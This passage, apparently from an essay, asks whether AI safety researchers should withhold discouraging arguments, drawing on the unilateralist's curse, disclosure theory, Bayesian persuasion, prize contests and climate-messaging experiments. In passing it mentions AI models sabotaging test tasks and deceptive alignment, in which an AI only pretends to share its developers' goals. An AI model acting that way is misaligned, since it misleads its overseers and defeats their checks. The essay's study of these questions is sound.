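This is the unilateralist's curse, and it can occur even when no one is selfish or biased. The average opinion of the ten may be very accurate, but the person with the most favorable view of publishing decides for everyone, and in a larger group that person is likely to be further from the truth. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a wealthy Australian who imported a dozen or two wild rabbits in 1859. Many other people could have done the same. Austin reportedly said that a few rabbits could do little harm and would provide some hunting, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

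To avoid the curse, people can share their reasoning before anyone acts, hold a vote, or imagine how a vote would go. They can also demand a larger benefit before acting alone. In one of the paper's models, the true value of an action varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and so do people's errors in estimating it. If only one person can act, they should do so whenever their estimate is above zero. If two people can act, each should do so only if their estimate is above 0.54, and if four can, only if it is above 1.

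This advice suits a virus genome better than a discouraging argument. The curse is milder when people can undo a mistake, and a good reply can undo at least some of the effect of a bad argument. Discussing a discouraging argument with colleagues first is also much safer, because alignment researchers ought to hear it anyway, whereas a biologist who describes a dangerous virus to nine colleagues has already spread the secret.

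The same calculation is a reason to reject a rule that lets any one person veto publication. If publishing the argument would do good, but each of the ten researchers has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it would do harm, there is a 65% chance that at least one of them will block it.

Bostrom and colleagues say the unilateralist's curse applies both when one person can act alone and when one person can veto an action. They illustrate the veto with a Norse myth in which the goddess of the underworld agreed to release the god Baldr if everything wept for him. Everything did except one giantess, and Baldr stayed dead. Anyone who cites the curse as a reason for caution therefore can't also hold that one worried colleague, reviewer or funder should be able to stop publication.

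A majority vote does far better than either rule if the ten researchers make their mistakes independently. Six or more of them will then be wrong together only about once in 7,000 decisions. But AI safety researchers read the same essays, attend the same conferences and often depend on the same funders. If they were always right or wrong together, the vote would go wrong 10% of the time, just as one person would.

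A vote also raises the question of who should take part. Bostrom and colleagues considered including everyone the decision affects, as well as those able to act. For a discouraging argument, that would include students and donors who may be wasting their time or money. They can't vote on a particular argument without hearing it, but they could say in advance which kinds of argument they would want to hear. Most would presumably want to hear an argument showing that their work was pointless.

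Bostrom and colleagues also conceded, against their own advice, that much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whose contemporaries would have voted against them. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was, although most people with access to them presumably thought that leaking them would do no good. Bostrom and colleagues answered that people may remember the mavericks who succeeded better than those who did damage, and suggested that the curse used to do some good by offsetting scholars' excessive deference. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses their concession about mavericks against them. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues more narrowly that people who know about the curse and allow for it can largely escape it.

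More conformity will make decisions worse in a field that already puts heavy pressure on its critics. For most discouraging arguments, a sensible compromise is for the researcher to show the argument to several colleagues and at least one outsider, take their objections seriously, and then decide alone whether to withhold it. This reduces the risk that one person's misjudgement settles the matter, without giving anyone else a veto.

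### A committee for withheld research

Informal advice may not be enough for an organisation that wants to withhold research and still be trusted. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, has proposed a formal procedure as part of a code for the field. The code makes openness the default but allows four levels of disclosure:

- **Public.** Researchers release their code, data and results, as far as the law allows.
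- **Public with redactions.** They remove details that could help someone build or attack a dangerous system, and record why.
- **Controlled access.** They show sensitive material only to vetted outsiders, who can try to reproduce or break the result.
- **Delayed release.** They announce now that the material exists and why they are holding it back, and release it when the risk has fallen.

Navaie compares these levels of disclosure to how drug companies keep their manufacturing methods secret but publish trial plans and side effects. The levels would suit a reassuring result that depends on a new, commercially valuable way of training AI. The team could publish how often its model sabotaged the test tasks and let only vetted outsiders see the training method.

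Under the code, researchers can't restrict their own work without a committee's approval. The committee normally includes the lead researcher, a safety reviewer unconnected to the study and at least one outside expert. Its members sign a form stating who could misuse the material and how, how likely and serious the harm would be, whether a milder restriction would be enough, which level of restriction they chose, and when to revisit the decision. Their names go into a public log. Anyone who objects can ask for a second review by a committee with at least half its members new. Navaie fears that without such rules, the exception for information hazards could become "a cover for selective opacity".

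The case for withholding the argument that halved the researcher's estimate of the risk would look weak to this committee. The most honest answer to the committee's question about who could misuse it might be a student who believes it, and the members would struggle to approve withholding the argument for that reason. The company that would release its model at a 5% risk is a better answer, and would give them a more substantial concern to discuss.

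A deeper problem is that the public log reveals what the withholding is meant to hide. Anyone who reads that a safety group is withholding an argument that AI is less dangerous than people think has already learned the discouraging part, whereas someone who reads that a laboratory is withholding part of a genome still can't make the virus. Hiding discouraging arguments works well only if the hiding is also secret, as Sidgwick's esoteric morality requires, so no procedure with honest public records can do it well.

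Other parts of Navaie's code favour discouraging arguments even more directly. Researchers must report null and negative results, and institutions should reward people who find flaws in safety claims. Under the code, if a team says that its method reduces the risk of catastrophe, someone independent should try to reproduce or break the result before others rely on it. This is a standard for what people should believe, as is Yoshua Bengio's demand for very strong evidence.

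Such checks seem to be rare. In a pilot sample of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attempt to break its main claim, although nine discussed their own limitations properly. Ten papers are too few to give a precise rate for the field. The code is also only a proposal, and Navaie says nobody should treat it as a proven remedy before a venue, funder or laboratory has tried it.

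Bostrom gave a good reason to include outsiders in such decisions, which is that scholars tend to think their own field deserves support. This bias favours withholding discouraging arguments, because committee members' salaries may depend on the outcome. He also noted that secrecy has often served the people who control it, and quoted Arthur Kantrowitz's observation that insiders gain status from access to deeper secrets. But outsiders may not understand a technical argument well enough to judge it, and the insiders who appoint them may choose people who already agree with them. As with tests for harmful dissent, outsiders would also find it hard to estimate how much damage an argument would do without first deciding whether it is right.

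### Prizes for contrary arguments

Two large funders of AI safety went further than tolerating discouraging arguments, and offered to pay for them.

The Future Fund, a grant-maker backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, announced its competition in September 2022. Nick Beckstead of the fund said its interest in AI rested on hard judgement calls that outsiders hadn't examined enough. If "all of this AI stuff is a misguided sideshow", the fund wanted to find out quickly, because hundreds of millions of dollars depended on the answer.

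Beckstead put the chance of an existential catastrophe from loss of control at 15% if somebody developed artificial general intelligence by 2070. Anyone whose published analysis moved this estimate down to 7% or up to 35% would win $500,000. Moving it below 3% or above 75% would win $1.5 million. The fund offered similar prizes for changing its forecast of when such AI would arrive. It also offered smaller prizes of at least $15,000, including $200,000 for the best critique of one of its positions.

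The terms somewhat favored reassuring arguments over alarming ones. By Bayes' rule, lowering someone's probability of catastrophe from 15% to 3% takes evidence that is about 6 times as likely if no catastrophe is coming as if one is. Raising it from 15% to 75% takes evidence that is 17 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if none is. A fund that wanted to protect people's motivation would be unlikely to choose these numbers.

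Contestants could reasonably doubt that people who had already spent tens of millions of dollars on AI would admit a mistake. The fund therefore planned to have superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting shorter-term events, judge some entries separately as a lay jury. If they thought an entry deserved one of the largest prizes and the fund had not awarded it one, the fund would pay the author at least $200,000.

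The competition also had a rule about information hazards, which barred contestants from publishing concrete proposals for building artificial general intelligence. Those with doubts could ask a forum's moderators for advice or submit their entries privately. The fund clearly didn't consider an argument that it was wasting its money to be a hazard, since it was offering up to $1.5 million for such an argument.

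FTX then went bankrupt, the fund's staff resigned, and Beckstead wrote that the prizes would very probably never be paid. But the competition had already attracted public criticism of the case for AI risk. The Alignment Forum's *Future Fund Worldview Prize* page includes Katja Grace's "Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case" and an essay by Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman on why AI won't take over the world by superior scheming. Some of these people might have written their essays without the competition.

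Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had welcomed the Future Fund's competition and wanted to test its own arguments about AI too. In March 2023 it launched a contest offering $225,000 for essays on how soon artificial general intelligence would arrive and how likely people were to lose control of it (Schukraft and Favaloro, 2023). Schukraft reported 135 entries in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*. Two essays won $50,000 each, two won $37,500 each and two won $25,000 each.

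Most of the winners gave reasons to think such AI is less dangerous or further away. One first-prize essay argued that financial markets don't expect it within 30 years. In another winning essay, David Wheaton put the chance of deceptive alignment, in which an AI only pretends to share its developers' goals, at less than 1% by default. Open Philanthropy also gave $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for a tournament on existential risk, whose results it considered the best recent challenge to its own view of AI. The judges sometimes rewarded an essay whose conclusion they rejected, because its clear argument made it easier for other people to respond.

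These contests are good evidence that some major donors want to hear discouraging arguments, so a researcher can't easily claim to be withholding one on such donors' behalf. They don't show that either funder changed its grants as a result. Open Philanthropy awarded $300,000, less than a thousandth of the $336 million that AlgorithmWatch counted in Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants. But prizes reward people for findings that might otherwise cost them their income. A researcher who is afraid to publish such a finding could send it privately to the funder whose money is at stake.

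## What audiences infer from silence

Withholding a discouraging argument keeps people worried only if they don't account for the possibility that someone is withholding it. Depending on what they know about the speaker, audiences may be able to correct for this almost perfectly or not at all.

### Ten studies

Suppose the danger from AI is either high or low, and a legislator starts out thinking both equally likely. Researchers then run ten studies. Each has a 70% chance of an alarming result if the danger is high and a 30% chance if it is low, and any result that isn't alarming is reassuring. By Bayes' rule, each alarming result multiplies the odds of high danger by 7/3, and each reassuring one divides them by 7/3. After *a* alarming results and *r* reassuring ones, the odds of high danger are

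(7/3)ᵃ⁻ʳ to 1

Four of the studies are alarming and six are reassuring. A legislator who sees all ten would put the odds of high danger at 9 to 49, a probability of 16%. If the researchers publish only the four alarming studies and the legislator takes them at face value, the odds are about 30 to 1, or 97%, even though nobody has said anything false.

This trusting legislator would have ended up worried almost whatever the truth was. If the danger is low, three of ten studies will typically be alarming, and those three alone are enough to raise the legislator's probability that the danger is high to 93%. If the danger is high, seven will typically be alarming, which raises that probability above 99%.

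A legislator who knows that there were ten studies, and that researchers publish every alarming result, can infer that the six missing studies were reassuring. The legislator then gets back to 16%, so the researchers have gained nothing by hiding those studies.

Legislators seldom know how many studies there were, though. With four alarming results in front of them, their answer depends heavily on the number they assume:

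| Studies the legislator assumes took place | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of high danger | 97% | 84% | 50% | 16% | 3% |

A legislator who initially thought four studies and ten were equally likely will arrive at 57%. That figure is much too high if there were ten studies and much too low if there were only four, all of them alarming and all published. The legislator gives honest researchers' evidence less weight than it deserves because others in their position might have hidden something.

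*What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (Yudkowsky, 2007) makes the same point with a coin that lands heads either two thirds or one third of the time. Somebody flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. If they had decided beforehand to report those three flips however they landed, the odds are 8 to 1 that the coin favours heads. If they report every head and never mention tails, the other seven flips were tails, and the odds are 16 to 1 the other way. The listener therefore has to consider why the speaker reported those flips, as well as how they landed.

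In the comments, Yudkowsky applied this to the clever arguer from his parable of the two boxes. A listener should grow more confident with each sign the arguer mentions in favour of box B, then much less confident when the arguer stops, because the arguer evidently has no more to mention.

He also warned that people can abuse the idea by dismissing any argument they dislike on the grounds that the speaker selected it. Someone who already knows a dispute well has probably heard the best arguments for their own side, so they have no reason to imagine that the speaker is hiding better ones. An AI engineer who has read all the reassuring papers can't ignore an alarming result just because a safety group published it. A legislator who has heard about AI risk only in a single briefing has much more reason to be suspicious.

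### The disclosure theorem

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, showed that hiding evidence can be pointless. He imagined a seller whose boxes hold up to 100 apples. The seller may say as little as they like about the contents but can't lie, because the buyer can count the apples afterwards. If the label promises at least six apples, the buyer concludes that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have promised seven. If there is no label, the buyer concludes that the box is empty. The seller therefore does best to state the true number.

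Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for a salesman with several pieces of data about a product. If the buyer can tell when the salesman is concealing something, the buyer assumes the worst about what is hidden, so the salesman does best to reveal everything that matters to the purchase.

The same reasoning can apply to a safety group that wants a legislator to worry, for which the "bad news" is evidence that AI is safe. Suppose everyone knows that the group has tested a model on 100 tasks and has logs that anyone could check. The legislator thinks the model is equally likely to have sabotaged 5, 10, 15 or 20 of them. If the group always kept quiet, the legislator would guess the average, 12.5, so a group that found 15 or 20 would rather publish. Once the legislator realises this, silence suggests 5 or 10. The guess falls to 7.5, and a group that found 10 would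 rather publish too. That leaves only a group that found 5, so the legislator can infer that number from silence.

Silence could even hurt the group's cause more than publishing would. If the group found 15 but stays silent while it checks its logs, a suspicious legislator may assume it found 5 and is hiding the result.

### Which conditions hold for AI risk

The theorem depends on the audience knowing that the speaker has evidence. Milgrom acknowledged this but didn't explore what happens when the audience doesn't know. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers keep quiet about earnings forecasts that they could release without harming the firm's future earnings. He answered that investors can't be sure the manager has a forecast, so silence doesn't prove that the news is bad.

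Suppose the legislator thinks there is a 50% chance that the safety group never ran its test. A group that found 15 or 20 still publishes. A silent group may have found 5, found 10 or run no test, so the legislator's best guess is 10.8. A group that found 5 or 10 therefore does better by keeping quiet. A group that never ran a test does slightly worse, because the legislator would have guessed 12.5 if they knew there had been no test.

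The researcher whose estimate of the chance of catastrophe fell from 20% to 10% is in the position of Dye's managers. Nobody else knows that the argument exists, so silence will probably keep people worried. If a donor asks whether the estimate has changed and the researcher declines to answer, the case is much closer to the original theorem. The same is true of an organisation that announces a test and never reports the result. When an AI company does this, the public should suspect that the result was alarming.

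The audience must also be able to check what the speaker says. Grossman excluded boasts such as "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world", because a patient has no easy way to test them. Outsiders can check an experiment's logs if they can get them, and experts can look for mistakes in an argument. But nobody can check whether a researcher's private estimate of the chance of catastrophe is really 20%, or wait to see whether the catastrophe happens, so a researcher can easily pretend to have no doubts.

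The theorem also requires the audience to know what the speaker wants them to believe. This is clear enough with a campaign group, but less clear with a scientist giving expert evidence. In *Strategic Argumentation*, Dziuda (2006) analysed an adviser who might be honest or biased, and whose client doesn't know how many arguments there are. An honest adviser nearly always has arguments on each side, so a biased adviser usually admits a few points against their own recommendation to look honest. Dziuda's example was an advertisement for dBase IV, which disclosed that the software cost more than competing products and was worse at handling errors.

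In Dziuda's model, the client ignores the unfavourable arguments an adviser admits and counts only the favourable ones, unless the report is very balanced. A reader of an essay on AI risk could reasonably ignore a short paragraph of caveats in the same way, since an author who was leaving arguments out would have included one too. Real readers may give such caveats more credit than the client does.

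Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few of the salesman's facts. The salesman picks the most favourable ones, so the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the weakest of these. A legislator who gets a five-paragraph briefing from a campaign group could use the same rule. If the weakest paragraph is feeble, whatever the group left out is probably no better.

A visibly thin body of evidence can also arouse suspicion. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022) models an audience that doesn't know how much data the speaker started with but can see how much the speaker submits. Discarding inconvenient observations therefore hurts the speaker by making the evidence visibly thinner. Someone who knows that a safety group employs thirty people might wonder why it has published only four results.

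The theorem gives little support to the idea that withholding arguments is bound to fail in AI safety. Withholding is most likely to fail with experts and major donors, who know roughly what research exists and can ask about it. It can succeed with the public and with busy politicians, who don't know what to ask and are also the least able to protect themselves from a misleading selection of arguments.

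### Choosing the test

Someone who can't hide results can still choose what to investigate. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) modeled a prosecutor who has to report an investigation's full outcome but can decide how to conduct it. Of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty. The judge convicts anyone who is at least 50% likely to be guilty, and would acquit all 100 without an investigation.

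A perfect investigation would lead to 30 convictions. The prosecutor can get 60 with one that implicates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Each person implicated is then 50% likely to be guilty, so the judge convicts them all, despite knowing how the investigation works and why the prosecutor chose it.

The judge has no false beliefs about the defendants but gains nothing from the investigation. Convicting these 60 people and acquitting the rest gives the right verdict in 70 cases, the same number as acquitting everybody.

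A safety group could do something similar by designing a test that every dangerous AI model and many safe ones would fail, then publishing the design and all the results. This is easier to defend than hiding six studies out of ten, because a legislator who read the design would not be deceived and another group could run a more accurate test. But a group that wanted the legislator to decide well would run the more accurate test itself.

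*Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2025) examines whether a persuader gains an extra advantage by running experiments in private and showing only the best result. In its example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad, and a customer will adopt it only if at least 75% sure that it is good. A seller who chose one test and had to publish the result could persuade the customer two thirds of the time, using a test that all good products and a third of bad ones pass.

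Now suppose the seller can secretly repeat the test, with a 50% chance after each attempt of being able to run another. The customer knows this and so trusts a single pass less. To persuade the customer, the seller needs a stricter test, one that only a fifth of bad products pass on any one attempt. Because some pass on a later attempt, a third of bad products still get through overall. The seller persuades the customer two thirds of the time, as often as before.

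Arieli and Stewart show that a seller who experiments privately can never do better, on average, than one who chooses a test openly, if the customer reasons correctly and knows the seller's habits. Withholding results therefore persuades more people only if the audience misjudges the speaker. A safety researcher who expects to gain from silence is counting on donors or legislators to make that mistake.

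### True results that mislead policymakers

Tobacco companies relied on such mistakes. In December 1953, after news that tar from cigarettes caused cancer in mice, the heads of six American companies agreed to use science to respond to the findings. The following year, the research committee they set up sent a pamphlet to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers. It emphasised the independent studies that suited the industry and questioned the others.

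Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018) simulated this strategy in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*. In their model, an established treatment works half the time, and a new one works slightly more often, say 55% of the time. Scientists start with random opinions about which treatment is better. In each round, they try the one they favour on patients, share the results with colleagues in their network, and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule.

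Policymakers do no research and start out sceptical of the new treatment. They hear from some of the scientists and from a propagandist who searches all the scientists' work and passes on only the results in which the new treatment did badly. The propagandist invents nothing and has no influence on the scientists. Yet in many of the simulations, the scientists became more than 99% sure the new treatment was better, while the policymakers became almost certain it was worse.

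The propagandist relies on flukes. If a scientist tries the new treatment on ten patients, there is a 26% chance that it will help fewer than five of them. With 1,000 patients, the chance that it will help fewer than half is below one in 1,000. Small studies of a small effect therefore produce many flukes for the propagandist to share. Policymakers are harder to mislead when they listen to more scientists. But if each policymaker listens to a fixed number, adding scientists to the field often makes them easier to mislead, because the propagandist has more flukes to share.

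Propagandists can also run honest experiments and publish selectively. With 1,000 patients, their best strategy is to run 1,000 studies of one patient each and publish only the failures. If the treatment fails for 45% of patients, there will be about 450 failures, and anyone who sees only these will think the treatment never works.

The policymakers in this model treat the propagandist's results like any others, as the trusting legislator did with the four alarming studies. They can count the same result twice, once from the scientist and once from the propagandist. When Weatherall and colleagues prevented this double counting, the propagandist had less influence but the pattern was similar. They suggested that policymakers might protect themselves by allowing for selective sharing, but didn't simulate this. The model shows what selective sharing can do to people who don't suspect it. Most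 real legislators are probably more suspicious than that, but less so than the people in the disclosure theorem, who suspect everything.

AI risk has several of the features that help the propagandist. The evidence is ambiguous, many of the studies are small, and most politicians know only a few researchers. A safety researcher could object that the safety field, unlike the tobacco companies, is right, and that policymakers who hear only alarming results will reach the truth sooner if the danger really is high. But the trusting legislator reached 93% even when the danger was low, so politicians who later discovered the selection could not tell whether the danger was high or low.

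Matching every alarming result with a reassuring one doesn't solve the problem either. Weatherall and colleagues also simulated a journalist who gives policymakers one result from each side in every round. The policymakers still moved towards the truth, but never faster, and often much more slowly, than when the journalist chose two results at random or reported everything. A fair briefing on the ten studies would say that four were alarming and six reassuring, rather than describe one of each.

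A legislator who listens to both sides may still not hear everything, even though AI companies already publicise reassuring results. Yudkowsky noted that courts rely on hearing both sides, on the theory that either the prosecution or the defence has a reason to present each piece of evidence. He thought that two biased advocates were almost as good as one curious inquirer when a question has exactly two sides, but that many real questions have more.

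The arrangement also works only if each side knows about the evidence that helps it. A company can't publicise a reassuring argument that only a safety researcher has noticed. Competition can also reduce how much evidence experts produce. *Investment in concealable information by biased experts* shows that adding another biased expert, even one on the opposite side, can leave a decision-maker worse off, because each expert then has less reason to pay for research.

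### When less communication helps

One well-known result seems to favour keeping some findings quiet. The philosopher Kevin Zollman used the same kind of simulation, without the propagandist, to study how scientists should share their work. He found that a community can be less likely to reach the truth when everyone sees all the results than when each scientist hears from only a few colleagues.

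This happens because scientists learn about the new treatment only by trying it. If the first few trials go badly by chance and everyone hears about them, the whole community may return to the old treatment and never discover its mistake. If the scientists are arranged in a ring and each hears only from two neighbours, news of the bad results spreads slowly. Someone on the far side will probably still be testing the new treatment, and may collect enough good results to persuade the others to return to it.

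If a persuasive but mistaken argument that some line of AI safety research is hopeless reached every researcher on the same day, they might all abandon that research before anyone found the flaw.

But Zollman's scientists share all their results with their neighbours, successes and failures alike, and the network limits the spread of both equally. Withholding only the discouraging results is closer to what the propagandist does. It also reduces the diversity of opinion that makes Zollman's communities successful, which depends on some people continuing to test the unpopular idea. Among safety researchers, the unpopular idea is often the reassuring one, and people can't test it if they haven't heard of it.

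The benefit is also limited to hard problems, where there are few scientists, small studies or little difference between the treatments. It can disappear when somebody tries to manipulate the result. In other simulations, when an industry fed biased data to the scientists themselves, they did better if they were all in close contact. Weatherall and colleagues found that a slower network can also harm the public, because it prolongs the scientists' disagreement, which can give a propagandist more time and more fluke results to use.

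Zollman's result therefore supports independent inquiry more than silence. A team that receives a surprising argument could ask several members to assess it separately and write down their estimates of the risk before they compare notes. They could do this just as easily with an alarming argument, and they could publish the argument and all the estimates a month later.

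## Whether discouraging arguments discourage people

A researcher deciding whether to publish an argument has to guess whether it will lower people's motivation, and by how much. Psychologists have tested many similar guesses about climate change and a few about AI, and a good number were wrong.

The case for withholding an argument is weaker if few people would act on it. In the earlier example of the donor choosing between AI safety and malaria nets, publishing had an expected value of −4.55, assuming that a donor who believed the argument would move the whole grant. If only one in twenty such donors would move it, the expected value is about −0.23. The 99% threshold stays the same. But the formula leaves out other harms of withholding, such as colleagues choosing worse projects, and even a small harm of this kind would now outweigh the benefit.

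### News of progress

In 2014 global carbon emissions stopped growing for the first time in 40 years. Some commentators thought gloomy messages were wearing the public out and that good news would inspire people to do more. *A cautionary note about messages of hope* (Hornsey and Fielding, 2016) tested this idea. In a first study of 574 people, distress about climate change was more closely tied to motivation than hope was. In the main experiment, 431 people read an optimistic, pessimistic or neutral message about progress in reducing emissions. Those who read the optimistic message felt less at risk and less distressed than those who read the pessimistic one, and were therefore less motivated to help cut emissions. The optimistic message also didn't make them feel more able to help.

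This result supports the case for withholding, but the drop in motivation was relative to people who read a pessimistic message. When a researcher withholds good news from a donor, the donor usually hears nothing instead, so the neutral message would be a fairer comparison. The experiment also measured how motivated people felt just after reading, not what they did later.

Reassurance can have a similar effect on opinions about AI. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave 2,142 Americans positive or negative messages about AI's effect on the environment. The positive messages made people more optimistic about that effect, less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies for technology that uses AI. That seems a sensible response to what they were told. Good news about electricity use is very different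 from good news about extinction, but a legislator who heard only that a new training method had almost eliminated sabotage might well react similarly.

### Geoengineering

Climate scientists have faced a similar dilemma. Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight, for instance by brightening clouds over the sea. It might be fairly cheap, but it would leave the carbon dioxide in the air. For years many scientists were reluctant to discuss it because they feared that people would stop trying to cut emissions. Campaigners were reluctant to discuss adaptation to a warmer climate for the same reason. When the Nobel Prize-winning chemist Paul Crutzen wrote an essay in 2006 calling for research on solar geoengineering, some colleagues opposed its publication.

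The scientists feared what economists call moral hazard, in which insured people take less care. Just as someone with fire insurance may not replace old wiring, a public that knows about geoengineering may not support a carbon tax. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024), in *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*, accept that if information about geoengineering had this effect, that would be a strong reason not to research geoengineering. But earlier experiments gave mixed results. In one American study, reading about geoengineering lowered support for cutting emissions. In another study it raised support for a carbon tax, and in a German one it made people more willing to invest in cutting emissions. A fourth found no effect on willingness to pay taxes.

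Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo suspected that differences in method explained some of this disagreement. They recruited Americans for a study of "current topics", a description chosen to hide its purpose, and analysed the answers of 2,284 people. Everyone read texts about abortion and gene editing, and a third text about either geoengineering, ordinary ways of cutting emissions, or racism. Participants could earn up to 30 pence by answering questions about the texts, and could keep the money or give it to one of three charities, including one for climate change. They could also click on real petitions.

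| Third text | Gave to the climate charity | Clicked on the climate petition | Average support for a carbon tax (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racism | 14.8% | 15.8% | 3.80 |
| Cutting emissions | 14.3% | 16.2% | 3.81 |
| Geoengineering | 15.4% | 15.3% | 3.71 |

Every difference between the geoengineering group and the others could easily have been due to chance. The experiment was big enough to rule out a change of 5 percentage points in the share of people who gave to the climate charity, but not a fall of almost 3 points. A fall that size might matter, since it would mean losing nearly a fifth of the donors.

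In a much larger experiment, *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect*, Merk and Wagner showed messages to about 340,000 people on Facebook and measured their support for a big American environmental charity. Information about geoengineering, or about removing carbon dioxide from the air, also made almost no difference compared with ordinary climate messages, except when the messenger or the wording was extreme. That exception is a reason for concern if a lobbyist is likely to be the first to present a discouraging argument.

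In the experiment reported in *Anticipating moral hazard undermines climate mitigation in an experimental geoengineering game* (Andrews, Delton and Kline, 2022), groups of players had to prevent a simulated climate disaster. One player, the "policymaker", decided whether to use geoengineering, and the others were "citizens". The citizens showed no moral hazard, but the policymakers partly expected them to, and this mistaken expectation made the disaster harder to prevent. A safety researcher who withholds an argument because donors might lose heart could be making the same mistake.

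Overall, the experiments give little support to the scientists' old reluctance, at least for the public. They provide less evidence about governments and oil companies, which have their own reasons to welcome an excuse for delay. Geoengineering is also only a partial and risky remedy, and Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo's text described its risks. An argument that AI was never very dangerous would give people a much better reason to relax than geoengineering does.

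### Gloom

Arguments that a situation is hopeless may discourage people in a different way. *Can you picture it* (2025) describes a continuing dispute among scholars of climate communication. Some warn that frightening messages leave people feeling helpless, while others think people will become complacent unless they stay aware of the threat.

The largest test partly supported both views. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, recruited 59,440 people in 63 countries. Each did one of eleven short exercises meant to encourage climate action, or read a passage of literature as a control. One exercise was a "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of climate change. Participants then rated their belief in climate change and their support for policies such as carbon taxes, and said whether they would share a fact about the climate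 on social media. Finally, they could have up to eight real trees planted, but for each one they had to complete a tedious task of picking out certain numbers from a page.

The gloomy message increased willingness to share the fact by 12.1%, more than any other exercise. But it reduced the number of trees people planted and lowered support for climate policy among people who started with low or moderate belief in climate change.

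Gloom may not explain why some exercises reduced tree planting, because those exercises also took the longest and some participants may have run out of patience. Writing a letter to a child about protecting the planet also reduced planting, though the task isn't especially gloomy. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for the time people had spent, some of the exercises still had a negative effect. They suggested that vivid descriptions of the danger might make one person's trees seem futile, but they couldn't confirm it.

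Their project also tested how well experts predict such effects. Academics and members of the public forecast how each exercise would change the American participants' beliefs, policy support and tree planting. The academics did better than the public on beliefs and policy support, but neither group predicted tree planting accurately, even compared with simple rules such as assuming that nothing would have any effect. Researchers who withhold an argument because they expect it to make donors or students give up are making the same kind of forecast, usually without any training in psychology.

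Dire warnings can also make people doubt the danger. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows* describes experiments at the University of California, Berkeley, in which some people responded to frightening messages by discounting the evidence for global warming. This happened most among people who strongly believed the world is stable and fair. An essay arguing that AI will certainly kill everyone might therefore leave some readers less worried.

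### Whether people think action will help

Many researchers who study warnings think the response to a threat depends on efficacy, the belief that action can help. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues, 2025) divides efficacy into self-efficacy, the belief that you can do something, and response efficacy, the belief that doing it will make a difference. A gifted mathematician may be sure that they could do alignment research but think it would achieve nothing, while a nurse may think the research is vital but that they would be no good at it.

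In an influential 1992 model by the communication researcher Kim Witte, people who hear a warning first judge how serious the threat is and whether it applies to them. They ignore it if it doesn't seem to apply. If they feel threatened, they consider whether they can do anything that would work. People who think they can will try to reduce the danger. The others try to reduce their fear instead, perhaps by denying the danger or refusing to think about it. On this model, reassuring arguments discourage people by making the threat seem smaller, and hopeless arguments do so by making people doubt that anything they do would work.

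The best recent evidence for the importance of efficacy comes from *A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026), which compared 17 ways of encouraging 31,324 Americans to campaign on climate change. One of the most effective messages described successful campaigns, such as the Sunrise Movement's work for a major American climate law, and added that taking action would make people happier. It increased public advocacy, such as promising to attend a march, by 10 percentage points, and political advocacy, such as writing to a member of Congress, by 6 points.

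Further analysis suggested that the message worked mainly by raising people's belief that campaigning succeeds, although neither part of the message did as well alone. Another message that combined frightening predictions with solutions was less effective. Goldwert and colleagues contacted participants again two weeks later, but only a quarter replied, too few to show whether the effects had lasted.

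This seems to conflict with Hornsey and Fielding's result, since both teams gave people good news. A plausible explanation is that slower growth in emissions suggests the problem is going away, whereas a successful campaign suggests that campaigning works. Some good news about AI suggests both that the danger is shrinking and that safety work is effective. If a new training method almost eliminates sabotage, for example, a donor could reasonably respond by giving more to safety research. An argument that the danger was never large doesn't give the donor that reason to give more.

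Pessimism is also compatible with effort. Undark's *The Upside of Climate Pessimism* (2024) describes a study that distinguished two kinds of hope and two kinds of doubt about climate change. Constructive hope was the belief that "humanity will rise to the occasion", and false hope was the belief that nature would take care of the problem. Constructive doubt included the belief that most people are unwilling to act, and fatalistic doubt was the belief that humans can't affect the climate at all. People with constructive hope or constructive doubt were more willing to sign petitions, contact officials and support climate policies, while people with false hope or fatalistic doubt were less engaged.

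The study can't show whether the attitudes or the campaigning came first, since people who campaign may pick up constructive attitudes from other campaigners. But it gives a reason not to sort arguments into cheerful and gloomy ones. The argument that AI companies won't fix their models unless someone forces them to is gloomy, yet it might well make people campaign harder. The comforting thought that somebody will solve alignment anyway looks more like false hope.

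### Messages about AI

Critics of Yoshua Bengio and other worried researchers have predicted that talk of extinction will distract people from the harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this prediction in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines about either AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none.

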